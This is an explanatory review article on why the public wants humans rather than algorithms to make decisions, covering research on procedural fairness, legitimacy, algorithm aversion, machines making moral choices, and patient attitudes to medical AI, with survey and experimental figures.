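# Public Demand for Human Decision-Makers and the Legitimacy of Automated Decisions

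## What people ask for when they ask for a human, and how it is measured

Public demand for human decision-makers is the widespread wish that a person, not a machine, should make certain decisions, such as whether a patient has an operation, how long a convict stays in prison, who gets a job or a school place, and whom a weapon may kill. Software now makes or shapes many such decisions. Some people object even when the machine decides as well as a person would, and many of them drop the objection once a human signs off. Psychologists disagree about how strong the wish is and what causes it, while lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether institutions ought to satisfy it.

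The human–AI fairness gap is the difference between how fair people rate a decision made by a program and how fair they rate it when humans make it, with the case and outcome held the same. For example, a selective school could refuse an applicant in three ways. In the first, a computer program reads her file, estimates her chance of graduating, finds it too low and refuses her, and nobody at the school can change the result. In the second, the program produces the same estimate and refusal, but a member of the admissions board has to approve the refusal before the letter goes out, and does. In the third, the board reads the file without a program, arrives at the same estimate and refuses her. She is refused on the same grounds each time, so if people rate the program's refusal as less fair than the board's, the outcome cannot explain the difference.

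In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) presented 1,598 people in the United States with a school case close to this one, a case about police searches, and a case about where to settle refugees. They varied how much of the work the machine did and asked for a fairness rating from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair). They did not include the outcome, so respondents rated only the way of deciding, which is a slightly different question from the one the girl would ask.

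### Fairness, legitimacy and obedience

Procedural fairness is the fairness of the process used to reach a decision, and distributive fairness is the fairness of the outcome. In *Obeying the Law in America*, the psychologist Tom Tyler describes a case where a favourable outcome did not make the process seem fair. He interviewed people who had appeared in traffic court in Chicago, where judges commonly dismissed the case of anyone who turned up because they considered the trip punishment enough for a minor offence. The defendants paid no fine and got no record, but they were angry because they had wanted to present their evidence and hear a ruling on the ticket.

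In Tyler's account, people want a say before the decision, neutral and consistent rules, respectful treatment, and some sign that the authority has considered their needs and dealt with them honestly. It isn't obvious how well a machine meets these expectations. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach note that people could see a program as free of personal bias, but that someone whose case becomes a data point may not feel treated with dignity.

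Legitimacy concerns the decision-maker more than the decision. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide and that its decisions deserve acceptance. Normative legitimacy is whether the decision-maker has that right, whatever people believe. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" to mean only the belief, while the philosopher Joseph Raz used it to mean the right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) gives Raz's test, under which an authority is legitimate if people act more in line with the reasons that already apply to them when they follow its directives than when they judge for themselves.

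A school could hire somebody to sign refusal letters unread, and parents might well find this reassuring. A survey could measure their reassurance, but not whether the signature gives the school any better right to refuse a child. In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) asked Americans to rate companies' automated decisions, and were careful to measure perceptions without defending the practice. Some theorists don't separate perceived from actual legitimacy so sharply. David Beetham held that power is legitimate when its subjects' own beliefs would justify it, which requires more than their believing it legitimate. Even on that view, a poll alone settles little, since people may not have worked out what their beliefs imply.

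Tyler's larger claim is that fair procedures lead people to see an authority as legitimate, and therefore to obey it voluntarily, even when nobody is watching. His best-known evidence is a telephone survey of 1,575 Chicago residents, 804 of whom his team interviewed again a year later. People's own moral view of a law had the strongest influence on whether they complied with it, followed by perceived legitimacy and then the expected risk of punishment.

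That study measured compliance by what people told an interviewer. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, recall that when the first wave asked about taking inexpensive items from shops, all 1,575 respondents answered "never", and the second wave needed a scale with finer gradations near "never". Critics also question the causal claim. Thacher, in *The limits of procedural justice*, accepts that people who find procedures fair also tend to find authorities legitimate, but sees little evidence that deliberately making policing fairer increases public cooperation much. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, value fair treatment for its own sake and expect it to have only modest effects on obedience.

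Inferring defiance from perceived unfairness is even less certain for automated decisions, because the authorities in this research were police officers, judges, doctors and employers. A low fairness score for an automated decision is decent evidence of discontent, but predicting that the person affected will defy the decision is closer to a guess.

MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword. If Tyler is right that people accept losing because the procedure felt fair, an institution can win their acceptance by making its procedures feel fairer, without improving its bad decisions.

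### The jobs a human can have

"A human should decide" can mean several things. The human may decide alone, as the board does when it reads the girl's file without any program. The human may decide with machine advice, studying the case personally and treating the program's estimate as one more piece of information. The human may approve or stop a decision that the machine has in effect already made. Or the human may hear appeals, in which case the machine's decision takes effect and a person looks at it only if somebody complains.

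In a hybrid procedure, a machine recommends a decision and a human holds final authority. The term covers both using the recommendation as advice and approving it. An override occurs when the human replaces the machine's recommendation with a different decision. In their police case, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach told one group of respondents that the officer would always carry out a separate analysis before ordering searches. Another group read that the decision would "usually be based on the computer algorithm alone", with the officer checking only some cases. The officer has full discretion over the order in both versions, so a rule that gives a human the last word does not determine whether that person will analyze every case separately or check only some. The extreme case is the nominal reviewer, who formally approves a machine's decisions but seldom examines or changes them.

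Someone who approves an automated decision before it is sent out need never hear from the person it affects. An appeal board hears that person's objection, which is much closer to the say that Tyler's traffic defendants missed. Martin and Waldman described the two separately to their respondents. In some cases a professional was hired to oversee the automated decision, and in others a review board would take appeals.

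### Aversion and appreciation

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies comparing the predictions of statistical formulas with those of human experts, and found that the formulas did better overall. The experts did not believe the result. Anecdotes about such disbelief circulated for decades before anyone tested it properly.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, gave the still-used name "algorithm aversion" to the preference for a human's judgement over an algorithm's that is as good or better. In their main set-up, people used application data to forecast how well business-school students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts, some made 15 themselves, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model or their own judgement would determine a cash bonus. Across the five studies, the model did better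 in front of 83 per cent of those who saw both, but they were still among the least likely to choose it. Watching the model make mistakes lowered confidence in it, but watching a human make larger mistakes mostly did not lower confidence in the human as much.

The finding is narrower than is often assumed. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that people in those studies who had seen neither forecaster perform chose the model more often than the human. They also found the opposite tendency in their own experiments. In one, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. Those who believed the advice came from an algorithm moved 45 per cent of the way towards it on average, compared with 30 per cent for those who believed it came from other people. The effect was weaker when people chose between an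 algorithm's estimate and their own, and among professional forecasters.

Which tendency appears therefore depends a good deal on the task and on whom the algorithm is compared with. A meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, summarised by MIT Sloan, found that people readily chose AI over human experts for some tasks, such as forecasting stock trends. These findings are not quite about legitimacy, since someone can trust a formula to estimate a weight and still deny that it has any right to sentence a thief.

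### Polls, vignettes, conjoint experiments and bets

Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60 per cent relied on surveys and 12.4 per cent on survey experiments. They complain that researchers use "attitude", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably, although viewing a system favourably is different from being willing to use it.

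A poll with a good sample can show how common an objection is and whether it is growing, but it is poor at showing what people object to. Martin and Waldman cite a 2018 survey in which two-thirds of respondents found algorithmic hiring and financial scoring unacceptable. That figure doesn't show what respondents were comparing the algorithms with. One may have pictured a wise recruiter and another an overworked one. The figure would also look the same if most of them disliked credit scoring whether a person or an algorithm did it.

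In a vignette experiment, people judge short written cases that differ only in the feature under test. Versions are assigned at random, so a difference in average ratings is the effect of that feature. Martin and Waldman's respondents each rated 20 to 30 such cases. A typical case stated what a program decided (whom to hire, which insurance claims to pay), how it turned out, what data the program used and what safeguard the company had. Respondents used a slider to show how much they agreed that "This decision is legitimate", on a hidden scale from −100 to +100. In the version that varied only the type of decision and the outcome, a bad outcome lowered ratings by 44 points. Because outcomes can affect ratings this much, a comparison of human and machine decisions means little unless both reach the same result.

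People who read vignettes fill in whatever the text omits. If it gives no error rate, some will assume that the board judges applicants more accurately than the program does, and their fairness ratings will then reflect both a preference for humans and a belief about accuracy. *Evaluating the causal mechanisms from procedural justice to police legitimacy and compliance*, a study of American policing, warns more generally that researchers must check whether an effect operates only through the mechanism their theory proposes. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked for accuracy ratings alongside fairness ratings, which helps, but their study did not randomly assign respondents' beliefs about accuracy. The absolute ratings also deserve little weight, because average fairness in the same study fell from 5.05 on the first case people read to 4.78 on the third, regardless of the procedure.

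In a conjoint experiment people choose between options whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate the weight of each feature. The usual summary is the average marginal component effect, the mean change in the chance that an option is chosen when one feature changes. An invented example shows the arithmetic. Respondents see two admissions procedures side by side and pick one. Each procedure has a decider, the board or a program, and an error rate, 5 or 10 wrong decisions in 100, and chance sets both. Suppose respondents choose each kind of procedure this often, averaged over whatever rival appears beside it:

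| | 5 errors in 100 | 10 errors in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Board decides | 70% | 48% |
| Program decides | 54% | 28% |

Replacing the program with a board adds 16 points when errors are low (70 − 54) and 20 when they are high (48 − 28). The average marginal component effect of a human decider is the mean of the two, 18 points. Halving the errors adds 22 points when a board decides (70 − 48) and 26 when a program does (54 − 28), for an average effect of 24 points.

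The design suits the question of how much accuracy people would give up for a human decision-maker because it makes respondents trade one good thing against another. But the 18-point figure could come from a slight preference in everyone or a strong preference in a minority, so it does not mean that 18 per cent of people want a human. The comparison with accuracy also depends on the range of error rates the researchers chose. If the worse rate had been 40 in 100, accuracy would probably have far outweighed who made the decision. Respondents also do not have to live under the procedure they choose.

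Choices with real stakes address that last complaint. In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, each of ten forecasts earned a dollar if it was close enough to the truth. Betting on the model would have earned $1.78 on average and betting on oneself $1.38, so a preference for the human cost money. But such bets mainly show whom people expect to be accurate. They don't directly measure who people think has the right to decide, and researchers can hardly let a machine set real prison sentences to study how defendants react.

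Researchers disagree about how much the choice of instrument drives the results. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 effects from 76,142 participants over two decades of consumer research and found an average aversion to AI of d = −0.21, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly drawn rating of the human option would be higher than a randomly drawn rating of the AI about 56 times in 100. The effect was smaller in more realistic studies and has shrunk over time, to near zero in the latest years for judgements of competence and performance.

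So far this suggests that artificial set-ups exaggerate the aversion. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* describes another meta-analysis that points the other way. It covers only advice, and it found that the preference for humans was strong when people had to decide whether to follow the advice but faded when they evaluated it as bystanders. The two results may be compatible, since a study can be realistic in many respects without requiring anyone to act. Together, though, they rule out discounting every vignette result by the same amount. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked respondents whether they would want each procedure if the decision affected them personally, and the answers seemed no different from those about its use on the general public. But these respondents were only imagining personal consequences,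 such as losing a school place, rather than experiencing them.

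## Moral decisions and the belief that machines lack minds

People who accept an algorithm's advice about a stranger's weight may still object to a machine deciding whether a child has a dangerous operation. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), the psychologists Bigman and Gray traced this objection to what people believe about the decision-maker's mind. They ran nine studies with people in the United States and Canada, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks.

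In the first six studies, some respondents read about a human decider and others about a machine. They then rated, from 1 to 5, whether it was appropriate for that decider to make such decisions, whether it should make them, and whether it should be forbidden from making them (reverse-scored). Bigman and Gray call the average "permissibility". This measure is closer to perceived legitimacy than a fairness rating is, because it concerns who may decide.

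| Case | People recruited | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, no outcome given | 242 | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole, no outcome given | 241 | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Surgery, the child dies | 240 | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Drone strike, fails | 242 | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Drone strike, fails or succeeds | 485 | 3.53 | 1.90 |
| Surgery, the child recovers | 239 | 3.43 | 2.71 |

The parole case compared CompNet, a supercomputer, with a state committee of experts and community representatives. Neither this case nor the driving case gave an outcome, so respondents may have rated the machine lower because they expected worse decisions from it. The surgery case partly addresses this possibility by specifying the outcome. A boy hit by a car faces permanent paralysis unless he has an operation with a 5 per cent chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either a doctor or a computer system, HealthComp,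 decides to operate. The machine's rating was 0.90 points below the doctor's when the boy died and still 0.72 below when he recovered completely. In the drone case, too, success raised the ratings but did not significantly narrow the gap.

However, someone can accept that HealthComp was right about Jason and still expect it to be wrong about the next child. Part of the ninth study gives better evidence, because Bigman and Gray told respondents that Dr Jones and HealthComp each had a 75 per cent success rate before asking which should decide. Only 7 per cent chose HealthComp.

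### Agency, experience and the limits of mediation

Psychologists describe mind perception, the attribution of mental capacities to others, along two dimensions. Agency is the capacity to think, plan and carry out intentions, and experience is the capacity to feel things such as pain, fear or compassion. Bigman and Gray argue that people think a moral decision requires both, because the decider has to work out the consequences and care about the people affected. In their account, people see machines as having some agency but almost no experience, and so think machines should not make moral decisions. CompNet scored 2.73 out of 5 for agency and 1.20 for experience, while the parole committee scored 3.88 and 3.70. In some of the other cases, Bigman and Gray told respondents that the machine was "totally lacking in emotional compassion", but the results were similar when they left this out.

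The researchers used mediation analysis to connect these ratings to permissibility. This method divides an effect into a part that runs through some third factor and a remainder. The first step estimates how much less mind people see in the machine than in the human. The second estimates how much permissibility rises with perceived mind among people who read about the same decider. Multiplying the two estimates gives the part that runs through mind. Of the 1.6-point gap in the parole study, about 0.8 points ran through agency, 0.2 through experience and 0.6 through neither. In Jason's case, more of the effect ran through experience than through agency when he died, but experience had no detectable role when he recovered.

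The same results could arise if the causation ran the other way. People were randomly assigned a decider to read about, but how much mind they saw in it was not randomized, and a respondent who disliked the idea of a computer granting parole may have rated its mind lower for that reason. The drone data are weak evidence of this, because respondents attributed more mind to the deciders when the strike succeeded, although success says little about whether a decider can feel fear. A general distrust of computers could also lower both the mind ratings and approval of the computer as decider. And because the agency questions in the parole study asked whether the decider was intelligent and could think things through, some of the apparent effect of agency may reflect ordinary doubt about competence.

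In a stronger test, a follow-up with 485 people, Bigman and Gray randomly varied whether a human officer was described as high or low in agency and high or low in experience. Permissibility was 3.27 with high agency and 2.71 with low agency, and 3.24 with high experience and 2.76 with low experience. This is good evidence that perceived mind affects whom people will accept to make moral decisions when the candidates are human.

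### Three attempts to make the machine acceptable

The matching experiment on a machine was less successful. Some respondents heard HealthComp say in a flat voice that it had no emotions, while others heard it claim in an expressive voice to have them. The expressive version raised perceived experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but permissibility rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The manipulation may have been too weak, since human doctors scored about 4 for experience. Bigman and Gray suspect instead that a machine that seems to have feelings unnerves people (the "uncanny valley"), which would cancel the benefit. Their explanation is plausible, since *Moral Uncanny Valley* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis, 2021) found that a robot's appearance affects how people judge its moral decisions. However, the HealthComp study did not measure unease.

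When people could compare HealthComp's 95 per cent success rate with the doctor's 75 per cent, the share choosing HealthComp rose from 7 to 72 per cent. But when separate groups each rated a single decider, a better success rate made no detectable difference. HealthComp with a 95 per cent rate scored 2.63, while a doctor with a 75 per cent rate scored 2.94, even though everyone had read that doctors average 75 per cent.

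The remaining remedy was to make the machine an adviser. Of 100 people, 4 wanted HealthComp to decide, 32 wanted Dr Jones to decide alone, and 64 wanted Dr Jones to decide after hearing HealthComp's recommendation. Most people therefore did not mind a machine taking part. The study doesn't show how large the doctor's role must be for people to accept the machine's involvement. Later experiments on human sign-off examine this more closely. Bigman and Gray call the adviser and voice studies relatively inconclusive.

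### Distrust of cost-benefit reasoning

Bigman and Gray never compared moral decisions with other kinds, so a general dislike of machines making decisions could have produced their results. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) made that comparison in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*. They asked 706 people to imagine that their health insurer was going to hand one of seven decisions to an algorithm, and to rate how likely they would be to switch insurers as a result. The average rating ranged from 1.81 out of 5 for choosing who receives advertisements to 3.38 for deciding whether to cover a prescribed medicine. It was higher for decisions that people gave more moral weight (a correlation of .93 across the seven).

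Dietvorst and Bartels think the trouble is maximisation, meaning that the decider picks whatever scores best on a measured outcome and ignores everything else. People expect this of algorithms more than of humans, and find it wrong where somebody's health or rights are at stake. If that is right, they should also object to a human who maximises. In a further experiment, respondents read about a new decider for the prescriptions, either an employee or an algorithm. Some also read that the insurer would train the decider to weigh only measurable costs and benefits. The averages below, for the 1,500 people who passed the comprehension questions, show how likely they were to leave the insurer:

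| | No such training | Trained to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Human employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

People liked the arrangement much less when the employee was trained to maximise, even though the employee still had a human mind. Training both deciders to maximise cut the gap between them from 0.81 points to 0.42, so distrust of maximising may explain around half of it in this case. The rest could come from beliefs about minds, or from a hope that a human would depart from the instructions when following them would be cruel. An insurer is also easy to distrust, since customers may take "costs and benefits" to mean the company's own.

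Myers and Everett ran four studies with 2,604 people for *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*. Respondents expected AI advisers to be more willing than human ones to recommend whatever produces the most good overall, and they distrusted advisers who reasoned this way.

Findings about blame complicate this explanation. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) reviews experiments in which a human or a machine must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. People blame a human more for making the sacrifice than for refusing, but with a machine this pattern disappears or reverses. People may not want a decision-maker that always tries to save the most lives, but once a machine has the role, they seem to forgive it for doing so more readily than they would forgive a person.

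### Unfamiliarity

People may simply object to machines in roles where they have never heard of machines being used. In *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?* (2018), Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues ran three surveys of about 100 people each, using 18 scenarios that included criminal sentencing and how closely a car should follow the one in front. In the two surveys that measured familiarity, people were more willing to let computers make a given decision if they already knew of computers making it. Political views, empathy, appetite for risk and age did not consistently predict people's answers. Whether a human could override the computer made no difference either. This is compatible with the popularity of the doctor advised by a machine, because that doctor makes the decision, whereas a person who can override a computer may never do so.

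Kramer and colleagues then tried to create familiarity by having respondents read an article about kidney exchanges, which match patients whose willing donors are medically unsuitable for them. Afterwards, respondents moved about half a point towards letting computers run an exchange. Even the version that only mentioned computers as a possibility had an effect. But everyone read some version of the article and answered the same question before and after, so a few may have changed their answers because they guessed the researchers expected it.

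In a final study, 154 people moved 0.78 points towards computers when they imagined learning from a trusted authority that computers already did this work. But when they also imagined hearing that nobody had enough data to compare success rates, they moved 0.29 points towards humans. Familiarity seems to help largely because people assume that a system already in use must work. So its effect does less to challenge the explanation based on minds than to show how much these ratings depend on expected competence.

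### Blame, outrage and motive

People might also keep machines away from moral decisions because they would blame a machine more harshly when something went wrong. Consistent with this, Bonnefon and colleagues report that people blame a self-driving car more than a human driver for a comparable crash. But when the car and its driver both make mistakes, people usually blame the driver more, and psychologists don't yet know why.

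*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies, mostly about hiring processes that disadvantage women. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less inclined to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. The researchers attribute this to people seeing less prejudice in an algorithm than in a recruiter. So the belief that machines lack minds, which leads people to object to machines making moral decisions, can also lead them to excuse a machine and the company that uses it. But companies also get less credit when an algorithm reduces inequality than when their employees do.

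People sometimes do attribute motives to algorithms. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reported the opposite pattern in four studies with 1,252 people, who thought sexism motivated an algorithm more than a human who had done the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so the disagreement is not between rival research groups. The conflicting results leave the size and even the direction of the effect uncertain.

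A machine's apparent lack of motives can make people prefer it. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) studied "moral compliance", the enforcement of a rule that someone else has already set, such as a ban on forced labour. In one experiment, 299 people read about a bank that used either an AI or an executive to do this. They rated the AI arrangement 5.24 out of 7 and the human one 4.21, and they suspected the AI less of ulterior motives (3.02 against 4.36). The design favoured the AI, because respondents also read that the bank paid its executives according to profit. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a blanket objection to machines in moral matters. It fits Dietvorst and Bartels's account fairly well, since enforcing a settled rule doesn't require weighing one person's interests against another's.

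### Whether the aversion has shrunk

There is little sign that people have come to accept machines making moral decisions, although the evidence from current models is mostly indirect. In Nyilasy and colleagues' final experiment, participants' preference for AI was weaker for making moral decisions than for enforcing rules. Zehnle and colleagues found that consumers had become less averse to AI, but this change concerned judgements of competence and performance, so it may not extend to whether AI has the right to decide about a child's surgery.

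Perceptions of mind and of moral standing may also be diverging. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports how people rated 26 entities, including ChatGPT, on both. The two ratings were associated, but they ranked the AI systems differently, and moral ratings were higher than ratings of mind. Among the AIs, people rated a self-driving Tesla highest for moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong, placing it about level with a chimpanzee and below a corporation. If people can see a car as a moral agent without seeing much of a mind in it, mind perception can't be the whole explanation.

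AI influenced people's moral judgements in two experiments. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30 per cent of participants completely reversed a judgement about a moral dilemma after reading a language model's counterarguments. No comparison group read a human's arguments, so it is unclear how much the source mattered. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), people made moral choices alongside either an AI model or a human group. One participant thought an option "categorically wrong" until the AI pointed out an ambiguity, but participants did not generally treat the AI as a definitive moral authority, and some found its decisions ruthless. Accepting a machine's argument is a smaller concession than letting it decide, because the person who changes their mind still makes the choice.

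## Medical decisions and the wish to be treated as an individual

The people who judged HealthComp were deciding about a stranger's child, whereas polls about health care ask people about their own treatment. The answers depend heavily on what the machine would do. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults about eight health care tasks. For each task, respondents said whether they were open to AI doing it alone, to AI doing it with a final human review, or to neither.

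Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) report in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* that 78 per cent of respondents would let AI translate for a patient, 52 per cent with human review and 26 per cent without. Only 12 per cent wanted no AI in translation. For decisions on insurance claims, 46 per cent wanted no AI at all and 5 per cent would let it decide alone. Support for AI making diagnoses alone was similarly low, although about half or more would let AI analyse scans and lab tests if a human reviewed the results. Since reading a scan can be the main part of making a diagnosis, people seem to object less to AI doing the analysis than to AI making the final decision.

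Few patients have ever met the person who decides their insurance claim, so the hostility over claims probably has another source as well. According to *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), at least half of respondents had little or no confidence in how insurance companies would handle AI, compared with 25 per cent for doctors. Some of the 46 per cent may dislike the way insurers decide claims, whether or not AI is involved.

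Pew also asked how people would feel if their own doctor used AI for things like diagnoses and treatments. Sixty per cent said uncomfortable and 30 per cent comfortable. The table combines figures from Pasquini's *Appendix* (2026) to the survey with the income figures in the news report:

| Group | Comfortable |
|---|---|
| All adults | 30% |
| Higher income | 43% |
| Lower income | 22% |
| Aged 18–29 | 23% |
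| Aged 65 and over | 34% |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 39% |
| White | 31% |
| Black | 30% |
| Hispanic | 24% |

Ethnic differences were larger for insurance claims. About 65 per cent of Asian adults would accept AI having some role, compared with 45 per cent of Hispanic, 40 per cent of White and 39 per cent of Black adults. The income gap may arise because richer patients expect AI in addition to a doctor while poorer patients expect it instead of one, but these figures can't confirm that.

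The age pattern suggests that the objection may not fade as AI spreads. Between 2022 and 2026 the share of adults under 30 who thought AI would worsen patients' health rose from 29 to 45 per cent. Among those aged 65 and over, the share expecting better health rose by 8 points, to 42 per cent.

### How much a right to override changes the answer

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* that over half of American adults in a November 2026 Gallup poll were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions, provided that a clinician could review and override them. That is far above Pew's 30 per cent, even though Gallup described AI as making the decisions and Pew described a doctor using it. Pew's question did not specify who would have the final say, so Gallup's mention of the override may have reassured people about what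 is, on paper, a larger role for AI. The polls can't establish this because their samples and wording differed, but the gap is large enough to make the explanation worth testing.

Clinicians expected more resistance than patients expressed. Yesil (2026), in *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect*, reports that 36 per cent of primary care clinicians believed their patients were comfortable with AI-driven decisions, 20 points below patients' own openness. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, takes the poll to show that doctors are less comfortable than patients, but the 36 per cent figure measures clinicians' beliefs about their patients, not their own comfort. Doctors' own views seem fairly favourable in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Over 80 per cent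 of the 1,692 respondents used AI professionally, mostly for documents and summaries, and more than three-quarters thought it helped them care for patients.

The polls also show different trends. Vaidya says patients are growing more comfortable with AI. Pain News Network's *Patients Are Becoming Less Open to AI in Healthcare* covers an Ohio State poll in which openness to AI in one's own care fell from 52 per cent in 2024 to 42 per cent in 2026. Gallup asked about AI that a clinician could override, so both findings could be right if people are becoming more comfortable with supervised AI but less open to AI in general.

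### Uniqueness neglect

A woman with chest pain might worry that a program will compare her with thousands of other patients and miss that her pain began after a fall. Psychologists call this worry "uniqueness neglect", the belief that a machine will overlook what is particular to one's case. Some doctors share it. Tripathi, a physician interviewed by Pain News Network, warned patients that AI "doesn't understand your story".

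The idea comes from *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019). In its early experiments, people were less likely to use health care from an automated provider than from an equally competent human, and they were willing to pay less for it. They also gave less weight to a provider's better performance when the provider was automated. Some of these choices were real and others hypothetical, and the result held both when people judged one provider alone and when they compared two.

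The later experiments looked for the cause. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unusual than others, and a mediation analysis suggested that the effect ran through uniqueness neglect. Those two results are open to the doubts that apply to Bigman and Gray's mediation analysis, since nobody randomly assigned people a sense of their own uniqueness. But Longoni and colleagues then varied the situation itself, and the worry disappeared under three conditions:

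- when they described the AI's care as personalised
- when the care was for somebody else
- when the AI supported a human provider's decision and did not replace it

The worry vanished when the patient was someone else, which is the most telling result. If people simply thought machines were bad at medicine, they should have worried about other patients too. The result also limits what the theory can explain, since Jason was a stranger to the people who objected to HealthComp operating on him. Uniqueness neglect seems to arise when people think about their own care, so beliefs about a machine's mind or its cost-benefit reasoning are better candidates for explaining objections on someone else's behalf.

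The word "personalised" can reassure patients even when their care isn't tailored to them. A summary from NYU Stern, the business school where Bonezzi worked, recommends increasing the *perceived* personalisation of medical AI and having physicians verify and endorse its advice. A clinic could increase perceived personalisation by rewriting its brochure, even if the program still took no account of the fall that caused a patient's chest pain.

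### Whether better performance can outweigh the worry

The psychologists Pezzo and Beckstead asked in a 2020 commentary whether patients treat a human provider as a requirement or as one advantage among several. If it is a requirement, no improvement in a machine's accuracy will persuade them. In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied that they had claimed only that patients prefer a human when all else is equal, and that patients weigh this preference against other things. In their rejoinder, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) welcomed the clarification and called uniqueness neglect a promising explanation, but noted that Longoni and her colleagues had focused little in their 2019 paper on cases where the AI was better than the human.

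*Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* reports a later American experiment that covers those cases. Respondents imagined choosing between a human doctor and an AI clinic, and 52.9 per cent chose the doctor. When their own doctor told them that studies had proven the AI more accurate than specialists, the odds of choosing the AI rose by a factor of 1.48. Someone otherwise equally likely to choose either would then have a 60 per cent chance of choosing the AI. So accuracy does matter, as Longoni and colleagues had said, but many people still choose the human doctor even when told that the AI is proven to be more accurate than specialists.

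In the same experiment, personalisation multiplied the odds by 1.27, enough to raise an even chance to about 56 per cent. This is weaker evidence for uniqueness neglect than it appears, because the text promised that the clinic's staff would "carefully listen" to the patient and hold a 45-minute interview. Some respondents may have welcomed this human attention more than the prospect of a better-informed machine.

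Other work challenges the finding that people stop worrying when AI only assists. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports on 2,280 people who saw identical medical advice attributed to an AI, a human physician, or a human with AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they were told AI had any part in it, even alongside a physician. The label "human + AI" doesn't specify who was in charge, which may explain some of the disagreement between the findings. If it doesn't, doctors who admit to using AI lose some of their patients' trust, and supervising the AI reduces patients' objections without removing them.

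Patients may also overestimate how unusual they are. *Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals* extends the theory to AI systems that rate people's moral character. People underestimated how many others shared their moral profile and believed that AI would be less accurate for unusual profiles, so they expected it to misjudge them. If patients make the same mistake about their bodies, much of the fear is misplaced for typical patients, though it would still be sensible for someone with a rare disease.

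*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) offers an explanation beyond uniqueness neglect, which Longoni and Morewedge had earlier helped to identify. It found that people resist medical AI partly because algorithms seem hard to understand, and partly because they overestimate how well they understand a doctor's reasoning.

### Wanting a relationship, and wanting someone to answer for errors

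Some patients might be dissatisfied with a machine even if it took account of everything particular to them, because they value knowing their doctor. In the Pew survey, 47 per cent expected AI to make relationships between patients and providers worse, and only 10 per cent expected it to improve them. Physicians in the American Medical Association's survey also named this relationship and privacy as their greatest concerns. But wanting a relationship with a doctor is somewhat different from wanting a human to make the decision, because a kind doctor who knew the patient well could explain and carry out a treatment that a machine had chosen.

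Other patients may want somebody who can be sued, disciplined or made to apologise if the treatment goes wrong. This person need not know the patient or have made the decision. The evidence for this comes more from doctors than from patients. Doctors told the American Medical Association that clear rules on liability for errors would help them adopt AI. But their interest differs from the patient's, since a doctor may want clear rules to avoid being blamed for a machine's mistake.

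The Gallup result can't distinguish these motives from concern about uniqueness neglect. A clinician with the power to override the machine might notice an overlooked detail, maintain the relationship and answer for the outcome, so a patient with any of these concerns would welcome one. An experiment could test the concerns separately by offering patients a machine that knows their full history but involves no doctor, a familiar doctor who must follow the machine, or a stranger who accepts legal responsibility for the machine's decisions.

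Until someone runs it, the tasks that people reserve for humans give a rough indication. Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026) asked 1,000 American adults which tasks they would trust only a human provider to do:

| Task | Only a human |
|---|---|
| Adjusting medicines | 62.9% |
| Addressing concerns about medicines | 57.5% |
| Emotional support | 54.8% |
| Saying whether a medicine is necessary | 53.3% |
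| Interpreting lab data or health records | 50.9% |
| Dietary advice | 31.8% |

If the relationship mattered most, emotional support would probably rank first. Uniqueness neglect doesn't fully explain the order either, because good dietary advice depends on a person's habits, illnesses and tastes, yet fewer than a third insisted on getting it from a human. The order seems to follow more closely how much harm a mistake could do.

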